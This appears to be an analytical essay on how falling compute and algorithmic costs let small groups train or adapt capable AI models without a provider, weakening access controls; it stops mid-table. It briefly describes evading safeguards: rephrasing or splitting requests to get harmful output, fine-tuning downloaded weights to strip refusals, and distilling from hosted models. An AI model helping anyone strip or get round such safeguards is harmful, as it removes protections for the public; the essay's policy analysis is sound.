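# The falling cost of training capable AI models without a provider, and when access controls stop mattering

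## Access controls and training a model without a provider

AI companies offer their strongest models mainly as hosted services, where the model stays on the company's computers and customers send it requests over the internet. The company can refuse a customer, log their requests or close their account. It can do none of this to a group that runs its own copy of a model on its own machines. The group may have downloaded a model that a developer published, or trained one itself. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability falls over time. How long companies can prevent serious misuse by refusing customers depends partly on how expensive it is to do without the companies' services.

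### Training and running a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the network behind such a model as layers of simple processing units, with a "weight" for the strength of each connection between units. People in the field usually call the whole set of parameters "the weights". Training sets the weights automatically. The model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a huge number of examples. The resulting weights fit in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

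Most of the computing goes into pretraining. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not well suited to any particular job.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical tool. In reinforcement learning, they score its outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers also use post-training to make the model decline harmful requests. This stage needs much less compute than pretraining but a lot of human labour, although artificially generated training data has begun to reduce that.

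Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and it takes more when the model works through many intermediate steps before answering. A group with its own weights has to pay for this compute itself.

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20, or a hundred thousand times less. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25, which is why developers split large training runs across many chips.

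### Providers and access controls

A provider is an organisation that runs a model for others and can refuse, log or end their use of it. OpenAI is a provider to the customers of its hosted models. A firm that runs somebody else's published model as a paid service is also a provider. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, but it is not a provider to the people who downloaded them, because they run the model without Meta.

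An access control is any measure a provider uses to limit who may use a model and for what. Providers check users' identities, train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of malicious use and shut them down. They may also release a model in stages, opening it to progressively larger groups and looking for problems before each step. None of these measures is fully reliable. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that monitoring misses some forms of misuse. This section is about a separate problem, which is that even a perfect access control cannot restrict a person who does not need the provider.

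A model may refuse a request because of a filter on the provider's computers or because developers trained it to refuse. The filter is not part of the weights, but the trained tendency is, so a downloaded model may well decline a dangerous request. However, its holder can train it further, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious users can strip out safety features this way. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll the release back. A refusal that survives in a downloaded model may slow a careless user, but it does not count as an access control because no provider decides at the moment of use whether to allow the request.

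A group's use of a model is provider-free when the group holds the weights and runs them where no provider can refuse, log or end that use.

A thief who steals the login to someone's account with a hosted model may gain access to a very strong model, but this use is not provider-free. Every request still passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can filter the requests, notice patterns in them and close the account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's own interface. Using the resulting model is not provider-free either, because the customer never holds the weights.

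Someone who steals the weights themselves gets everything that a download would give, possibly for a stronger model than any that developers have published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known case of such theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

Running a downloaded model on one's own machine is the clearest case of using AI without a provider. The developer cannot see what the user does with the model, and a safety update takes effect only if the user installs it. Deleting the original file from the internet does little once other people have copies.

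A group that trains a model on rented chips does not need a model provider, but it still depends on the cloud company that owns the chips. That company can demand identification, refuse the contract or cut off access to the machines. However, it does not run a model for the group, so the safeguards that AI companies build into their own services do not apply.

### Three routes to a model of one's own

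A group can train a model from scratch without a model provider by gathering data, pretraining a base model and post-training it. If the group rents chips, the cloud company can end its contract, but a group that owns its chips has no such contract. This route requires the most compute and skill.

In distillation, the group collects outputs from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to imitate them. The student has usually been pretrained already, so distillation replaces some of the later training, and seldom all of it. If the teacher is a hosted model, the group needs its provider while collecting the data, and the provider can detect the collection and cut off access. Once the collection is done, the provider cannot stop the training, because the group holds both the data and the student. The collection period can be short. The *International AI Safety Report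 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. If the teacher is a downloaded model, no provider can block the collection.

The third route begins with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Companies often call such models "open source", but Tse and colleagues reserve that term for fuller releases, since most developers publish the weights but not the training data or training pipeline. A group that adapts an open-weight model avoids the largest expense, pretraining, because the developer has already paid for it. A website that distributes models can remove one before the group downloads it. After that, only a cloud company can intervene, and only if the group rents its hardware. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise,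 and conclude that the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

Groups can combine the routes. A group that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on a stronger hosted model's outputs avoids the cost of pretraining, but it has to deal with a provider while it collects those outputs.

### The argument that access controls will lose their effect

The argument concerns small groups: non-state groups with money to spend, but far less than the leading companies. Budgets of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million serve as illustrations. None of the three would pay for a leading model from scratch today. In premises, the argument runs:

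1. The cost of matching a fixed capability falls fast.
2. Existing models make matching cheaper still.
3. The costs that remain come within a small group's means.
4. Some fixed level of capability suffices for grave harm, even when others have better models.

Hence, after a delay, refusing access to existing models no longer prevents that harm.

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of the falling cost. An investment of *i* dollars buys *H*(*i*) operations, where *H* stands for price performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys. Those operations produce a model with performance *A*(*H*(*i*)), where *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training methods need less compute to reach a given performance. Both functions improve with time, so the smallest investment needed to reach a given performance falls, provided the group training the model has enough data. More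 actors can then reach that performance, which is called the access effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced the term to describe the effect of methods that need less data.

The same improvements also produce a performance effect, meaning that every budget, including the largest, buys higher performance than before. Leading companies can therefore stay ahead even as the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls. This is compatible with Premise 1, which requires only that a capability some model has already reached becomes much cheaper to reach again.

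In the basic form of this model, each actor has only the capabilities it can train from scratch. Premise 2 drops this restriction. A small group may have a stronger model to imitate or a published one to build on, so it does not start where the first developer did. Distillation requires an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly push the best models further, but this does not hinder a group that only wants to match an existing model.

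Premise 3 covers more than the final training run, which produces the finished model. A group also needs staff who can carry out that run, data, hardware to run the model, and money for failed experiments. Pilz and colleagues caution that access to large amounts of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, since training at scale is a hard engineering problem. *How powerful AIs get cheap* estimates a soft ceiling of 10^35 FLOP, ten billion times the compute of GPT-4, for training a model that matches human scientific reasoning. It projects that a leading company could afford that run by the early 2030s and that the price would fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the next decade. This projection covers only the cost of training.

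Premise 4 depends on a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model makes a particular serious harm feasible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes tracking such a threshold from tracking the frontier. Someone who wants to know which company is closest to building human-level AI has to watch the best current models, while someone worried that a model could help a novice attack the US power grid has to watch every model above a certain level, including those the leaders overtook years ago. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, lists similar abilities in its definition of a dual-use model, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

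Premise 4 includes its last clause because defenders may have better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use this advantage for defence, for instance by finding weaknesses in software before a weaker model can exploit them. They doubt that this would work in every field, and say that biotechnology may favour the attacker. The argument holds only if there is at least one grave harm that defenders' better models do not prevent.

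Several authors have reached this conclusion or one close to it. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that dangerous capabilities spread even if the leading developers limit access to their models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they urge societies to also prepare for the spread. Toner comes closest to the full argument. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She argued that such a policy, if pursued indefinitely, would become more invasive and less effective as the cost of reaching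 a given level of capability fell.

None of these authors treats access controls as worthless in the meantime. There is a delay between a capability's first appearance and the point when a group with a given budget can reproduce it. Heim and Pilz call this delay a critical period, Toner calls it an adaptation buffer, and all three want governments to use it to prepare defences. Toner also approves of keeping new models private for months or years, because that lengthens the buffer. The delay is shorter for a group with $100 million than for one with $1 million, so a control can stop working against the first group while it still holds back the second.

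## The cost of a fixed level of performance and the price of compute

For most of the past decade, better training methods and better chips both made any fixed level of performance cheaper to reach. But in 2026 the price of renting chips rose sharply, and there is a serious argument that it could rise much further.

### From money to performance

In the formula of Pilz and colleagues, an investment of *i* dollars yields performance

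*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)),

where *f_h* is hardware price performance and *f_a* is algorithmic efficiency (*H* and *A* above). Performance means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of unfamiliar text. A capability is a looser thing, such as being able to solve coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute while capabilities can appear abruptly, so Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a capability once its performance passes some level.

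The performance effect follows directly from both functions rising over time. To see the access effect, suppose *i* dollars are just enough to reach performance *p* this year. Next year the same sum will buy performance above *p*. If performance rises continuously with spending, a group can then spend slightly less than *i* and still reach *p*. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up, so it reaches any given level of performance at a lower investment.

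Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe introduced both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They treated a more efficient method as if it gave the developer more data, for example by multiplying every data set by a constant. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to compute. If every operation costs the same, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is the number of operations needed divided by the number a dollar buys. If better methods halve the operations needed and the number per dollar doubles, the cost falls to a quarter. If the number per dollar halves instead, the cost stays the same.

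Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three investors who each spend a constant amount: a large company trying to build the best model in the world, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one, then the moderate firm, and later the individual. By then the large company and the moderate firm have models well beyond Capability X. The example gives no dates, and the length of each interval depends on how fast the two functions rise and how far apart the budgets are.

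The example also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods and chips, but large companies have an advantage in both. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A small group has to work with older methods until someone leaks or rediscovers the new ones. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do. Both advantages delay when a small group can reach Capability X.

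Leading companies have also increased their spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Extra spending by leaders makes Capability X appear earlier. In this simple model, it does not change when the individual can afford the capability, so the delay between the two grows. The individual's date would change if the leaders' spending also drove up the price of chips.

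The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of more than 200. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. Better methods explain most of the rest, since the compute needed for that accuracy was halving about every nine months.

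There is less evidence for language models. The $4.6 million figure for GPT-3 was a minimum estimate of its cloud compute cost, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. That implies the cost fell roughly threefold each year, compared with nearly fourfold for the image classifier. But image classification is a narrow task, and the language model rate relies on a company's claim about its own work. Both rates also date from a period when compute was getting cheaper, so projecting either onto 2026 requires checking what compute costs now.

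### Turning operations into dollars

Consider a training run of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the 10^25 that GPT-4 exceeded. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the H100, made by Nvidia, is a common choice. Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, imply that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format. That is its peak speed. In a real run the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% of peak, a plausible figure for a competent team, the sum goes as follows:

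- 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 3.8 × 10^24 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) = about 2.6 million chip-hours
- 2.6 million chip-hours × $2 = about $5.3 million

About 1,200 chips would finish the run in three months. A team that reached only 30% of peak speed would pay a third more.

The $2 price is out of date. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gathers list prices from 75 cloud companies. In November 2026, the median H100 cost $3.92 an hour on demand, meaning without any commitment. At that price, the run would cost about $10.3 million. The median for chips reserved in advance was $3.26, or about $8.6 million for the run. Prices vary widely by seller. Lium's median on-demand price was $1.79, which would lower the cost of the run to $4.7 million. IntuitionLabs found Amazon charging $5.97 in October for H100s that customers book and pay for ahead of time,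 which would raise it to nearly $16 million. These are all list prices, and large customers negotiate their own.

These sums cover the compute for one successful run and leave out everything else a group has to pay for.

### What a dollar buys in the long run

Estimates of how fast price performance improves over the long run differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.46 years for GPUs in general. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gives a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI included the cost of the server around each chip and adjusted for inflation when calculating this slower rate.

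A newer estimate, from Epoch AI, is higher. Between 2023 and 2025, the performance of AI chips per dollar spent on them rose by about 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips after the H100. The best Blackwell chip in the data, the GB300, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance.

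For a small group, 49% is probably too optimistic. The estimate includes the purchase price of the chips but not the servers, and it values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100 on this basis, but an outside customer could not have bought one at that price.

Even the optimistic rate is slow compared with the historical examples. If methods stopped improving, a training run that costs $100 million today would, at 49% a year, cost $10 million in about six years and $1 million in between eleven and twelve. At 30% a year, it would take nearly nine years to reach $10 million and more than seventeen to reach $1 million. Chips alone would lower the cost fairly slowly, so the first premise of the argument against access controls depends mostly on better methods for its speed.

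### Rents in 2025 and 2026

A small group is more likely to rent chips than to buy them, and rents need not follow purchase prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, passing $2 in late January. Rents had been falling in 2025, and most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall further once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys over 100 participants in this market and also helps buyers find chips, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it.

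Demand was the main cause. AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps for a user, use far more compute than simple chatbots, and image and video generation also grew quickly. Supply problems contributed too, as memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies postponed installations that would have added capacity.

Prices continued to rise after March, although the sources disagree about how much. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites data showing that between January and August the H100 rose from just under $2 to nearly $3, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another data firm, which found rises since January of 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. A couple of months' difference in dates does not obviously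 explain the gap between the B200 figures. The trackers may be following different kinds of rental, and I would not put much weight on any single percentage. But sellers' list prices have also risen. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

Renting a newer chip does not make compute much cheaper. In Sarı's index, the B200 rents for $7.99 an hour, about twice as much as the H100. If it does 2 to 2.5 times as much work, its price per operation is between 0 and 20% lower. Buyers got about 75% more performance per dollar from the comparable step from the H100 to the GB200. Cloud companies are currently keeping much of that gain.

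For a group renting H100s in 2026, *f_h* fell, although the model assumes that it always rises. To keep its costs level, a group that paid $2 an hour at the start of the year and $3.92 in November needed methods that used about half the compute.

### The argument that compute will become much dearer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, argues that compute prices will keep rising after their 2026 increase. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while the compute available to leading AI companies has been growing about threefold. To keep revenue growing that fast, companies would have to earn higher margins, devote more of their compute to serving customers, or earn so much from each chip that they could pay far more for it. He thinks margins cannot rise enough on their own and companies will not want to take too much compute away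 from training their next models, which leaves the third possibility, in which compute becomes more expensive.

To estimate how expensive compute could become, he imagines a model that matches a human software engineer and runs on a single H100. At current salaries, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, which he puts at 15 times the current price. That multiple implies a current rent of about $1.90 an hour. From the November median of $3.92 an hour, the increase would be about sevenfold.

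He also doubts that supply can respond quickly. The threefold annual growth in compute comes from better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and AI taking a growing share of the most advanced production from other devices (1.8 times). That share cannot grow for long, since he expects AI to take 86% of one leading manufacturing process by the end of 2027. Better chips and new factories alone would increase compute by only about 1.7 times a year.

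Other evidence supports the mismatch between demand and supply, if not the size of the price rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that in May 2026 demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a given model was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are. According to more recent headlines in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year because chips and software became better at that work.

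The weakest step is inferring a chip's rent from an engineer's salary. The rent depends on what the marginal customer will pay, and millions of artificial software engineers would presumably make each additional one less valuable. Dwarkesh replies that skilled immigration does not usually lower wages in the long run, but admits that a shock this large and sudden might be different. Tenfold growth in token use at today's prices is also weak evidence of how much people would use at ten times the price. Dwarkesh recalls the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who bet in 1980 that a set of metals would become scarcer and more expensive over the decade, and lost. He thinks chip supply is less flexible than metal supply, which seems right over two or three years, but he expects compute to become cheap again over longer periods.

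A further rise in the price of compute over the next few years seems quite possible to me. A tenfold rise is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it depends on AI revenue continuing to grow at an extraordinary rate and on models that can replace expensive workers outright.

### Who pays the higher price

The table shows how many operations each illustrative budget would buy if a group spent all of it renting H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The $20 row uses a price Dwarkesh mentions for his scarcity scenario.

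| Price per H100-hour | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $3.92 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| $20 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

At $20 an hour, even $100 million would buy less compute than training GPT-4 took, and the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $53 million.

A company that already owns its chips does not pay more for them when rents rise. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. The owner does give up the chance to rent the chip out at the higher price. But if rents are rising because models earn more, a leading company's revenue is rising for the same reason. A small group that trains a model for its own use has no such revenue.

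Long contracts give similar protection. SemiAnalysis found that AI companies dominate contracts of four to five years, often for tens of thousands of chips at a time. They have also been renewing their older H100 contracts, which keeps those chips off the market. Large buyers still pay high prices when they need more compute at short notice. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, which Dwarkesh puts at roughly twice the going rate. But Google pays that much for only part of its compute, while a small group arriving late pays the current price for everything it uses.

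It may also struggle to find the chips. In early 2026, half the cloud companies that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. With 64 H100s, the run described above would take almost five years. By November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings, though some of the others may have had chips too.

Contract terms make this worse. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A group that needs 1,200 chips for three months has little use for a three-year contract. It could instead rent 100 chips for the full three years, but the model's design would be three years old by the time training finished. Interruptible rentals avoid the commitment and cost a little over half the on-demand price, but the cloud company can take the chips back in the middle of a run.

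Buying chips would protect a group from further increases in rental prices, but 1,200 H100s at the 2025 price of $26,000 each would cost about $31 million, not including servers, buildings and electricity. Of the three budgets, only the $100 million one would comfortably cover that.

If a group has to rent compute, a price rise delays when it can afford a given training run, and the delay depends on how fast training methods improve. A tenfold rise in rental prices would delay the group by about two years if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, and by more than three years if they only halved it each year.

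## How fast better methods cut the compute needed

Estimates suggest that better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of between about two and about sixty each year. The run of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the previous section cost $10.3 million at November's median price. If chip prices stayed the same, a threefold yearly saving would reduce that to $3.4 million after one year, and a sixtyfold saving would reduce it to about $170,000. The estimates differ partly because data are limited and partly because the researchers are measuring different things.

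### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Measuring it requires each model's release date, training compute and score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks. If one developer reaches a score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress at that score is tenfold.

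Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Researchers often express it as "effective compute". Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and its previous methods would have needed 3 × 10^26 to do as well. The new methods have then tripled its effective compute. But the company never ran its old methods at that scale, so it has to estimate the 3 × 10^26 figure, usually by training several smaller models with the old methods and extrapolating.

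A small group that wants to match an existing model depends on catch-up progress, because frontier progress affects only how far ahead the leaders will be by then. The two rates can differ a lot. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can train on an existing model's outputs, know that the goal is reachable, and may be able to read how the first developer did it. But some methods help only in very large runs, so a leading company might gain a great deal from them while a group with $1 million gains nothing.

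### Estimates from scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it learns from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss *L*, a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, on collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The equation they started from is

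*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model could remove, and the remaining letters are constants. More parameters shrink the second term, and more data shrink the third.

Ho and colleagues modeled better methods by assuming that each parameter and each piece of data contributes more to performance in a later model than in an earlier one, with each contribution growing at a constant exponential rate. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data, so savings in parameters and data multiply. If better methods halved both the parameters and the data needed every 16 months, they would halve the compute needed every eight months.

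The fit gave a halving time of about eight months for the compute needed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end in 2023, before developers released reasoning models, which they train to work through many intermediate steps before answering. It is now mostly of historical interest, although forecasters still use it. Epoch AI's estimate from updated data has the same central figure but a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

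The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is untrue. Developers with more compute may have better methods too, in which case the fit cannot separate the effects of compute and methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, for this reason, progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated. One of the paper's authors accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 that the objection may be devastating.

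A later estimate covers more recent models and a broader range of abilities. Individual benchmarks wear out quickly, because models soon get nearly every question right, so no single test can follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the score rises or falls smoothly from there. They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

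*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

*k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Estimating *k* required families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Enough data was available for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. For a fixed capability *C*, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

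That result depends heavily on twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly saving, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold saving. The *k* for Llama 3.1 is low, meaning that extra compute added little capability, so the estimated contribution of methods is larger. The researchers doubt the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they estimated *k* from all models with known compute, the yearly saving fell to between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold, though they expect that approach to understate progress. A simple regression on the same data gave a twentyfold saving.

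The sixfold figure is also an imperfect measure of catch-up, because it tracks the models that were most capable at release and excludes distilled models, which a group trying to catch up would want to copy. Including distilled models changes the estimate only slightly, to fivefold.

### The line through the cheapest models

A more direct method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed score, without an equation for how capability depends on compute. The researcher picks a score and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher then plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against time and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly saving at that score.

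Ho and colleagues tried this in the 2025 paper for ten overlapping bands of capability. The median estimate was a saving of about tenfold a year, but the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. One company had probably trained its model less efficiently than the other, since methods did not improve fivefold in a month. Treating the difference as a trend would nevertheless give a saving of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

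Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, nonetheless thinks this is the right way to measure catch-up. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) combines Epoch AI's training compute figures for models from March 2023 to September 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten widely used benchmarks. He drew a line for each of twelve score levels and found a median saving of 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most came to 57-fold, rounded to 60× in the title.

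Scher's higher figure, the average, depends heavily on one score level. The compute needed to reach a score of 45 appeared to fall at a rate of nearly 30,000-fold a year between February and September 2025. Without that level, and with the other weights unchanged, the average would be about 25-fold a year. The median is the better summary because such extremes barely affect it. After considering other research, Scher estimates a saving of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

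He checked the trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which makes training much cheaper. The comparison goes as follows:

- Qwen2.5-72B: 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 8.6 × 10^24 after adding 10% for post-training
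- Qwen3-30B-A3B: about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Saving: a factor of 11 in about seven and a half months

If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an 11-fold saving should take 7.1 months. At 16-fold a year it should take a little over ten months, and at threefold more than two years. The newer model also scored higher, so the saving at equal performance was somewhat larger than 11-fold. The comparison is good evidence that threefold a year is too slow for recent catch-up. It is weaker evidence on whether 20-fold or 60-fold is closer to the truth, since Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

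The newer model was 11 times cheaper to train, but it costs more to run. At the prices Scher considers most representative, completing the index's tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, or about 11 times as much. The newer model is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving in training, because Scher also compared the two base models, before any training in reasoning, and found them very close in ability.

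### Shah's objections and what he conceded

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, challenged these results in a public exchange with Scher. He suspected that they were mainly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. In his view, both companies had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so a later developer could match their models with much less compute without having discovered anything new. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

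Scher had already tested how much each model mattered by removing the record-setters one at a time and redrawing the lines. Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model even at the one level where it set a record. Grok 3 mattered more, but the saving at its level was still extremely steep without it. When he removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then agreed that his own claim was wrong. He still thought the drop in the average was large for what was probably one model's effect, and said he preferred the median.

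Shah had also objected to the spread of the results. In one version of the analysis, the savings ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on the score level, and he argued that a method with such results did not deserve much trust. Scher replied that he did not trust any particular number either, which is why his own interval runs from 2-fold to 200-fold. Scher had previously assumed threefold savings, and most of the lines in the analysis were steeper than that.

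Shah's remaining objections all suggest that Scher's method overstates catch-up. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions and answers leak into training data over time (contamination). Either effect can raise a new model's score without improving its ability to match. Scher accepted both as important limitations. They matter especially to a group that wants one capability, because a cheap model may match an older model's average score but be worse at the task the group cares about.

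The two disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher likened them to the switch to a better network design, which everyone would count as progress. Shah answered that training compute used to be a fair stand-in for the cost of getting a result, but no longer is with reasoning models, because they move part of that cost from training to use. Scher thinks running costs are usually too small to matter to someone planning serious harm, and cites a study in which a model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah agreed that cost would not be much of an obstacle for the short tasks that models were then doing, but he thinks it is one for longer and more valuable tasks.

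The gain from reasoning may also have been a one-time gain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. A tenfold gain within the two and a half years of Scher's data would push the measured yearly rate above what can continue, unless a comparable gain follows.

Shah still agreed with Scher's main point. He thinks threefold a year is too low for catch-up, because the older estimates leave out post-training and the use of existing models to help train new ones.

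### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah also each predicted the least compute that anyone would have used, by 29 September 2026, to train a model scoring 65 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
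| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | about 13-fold |

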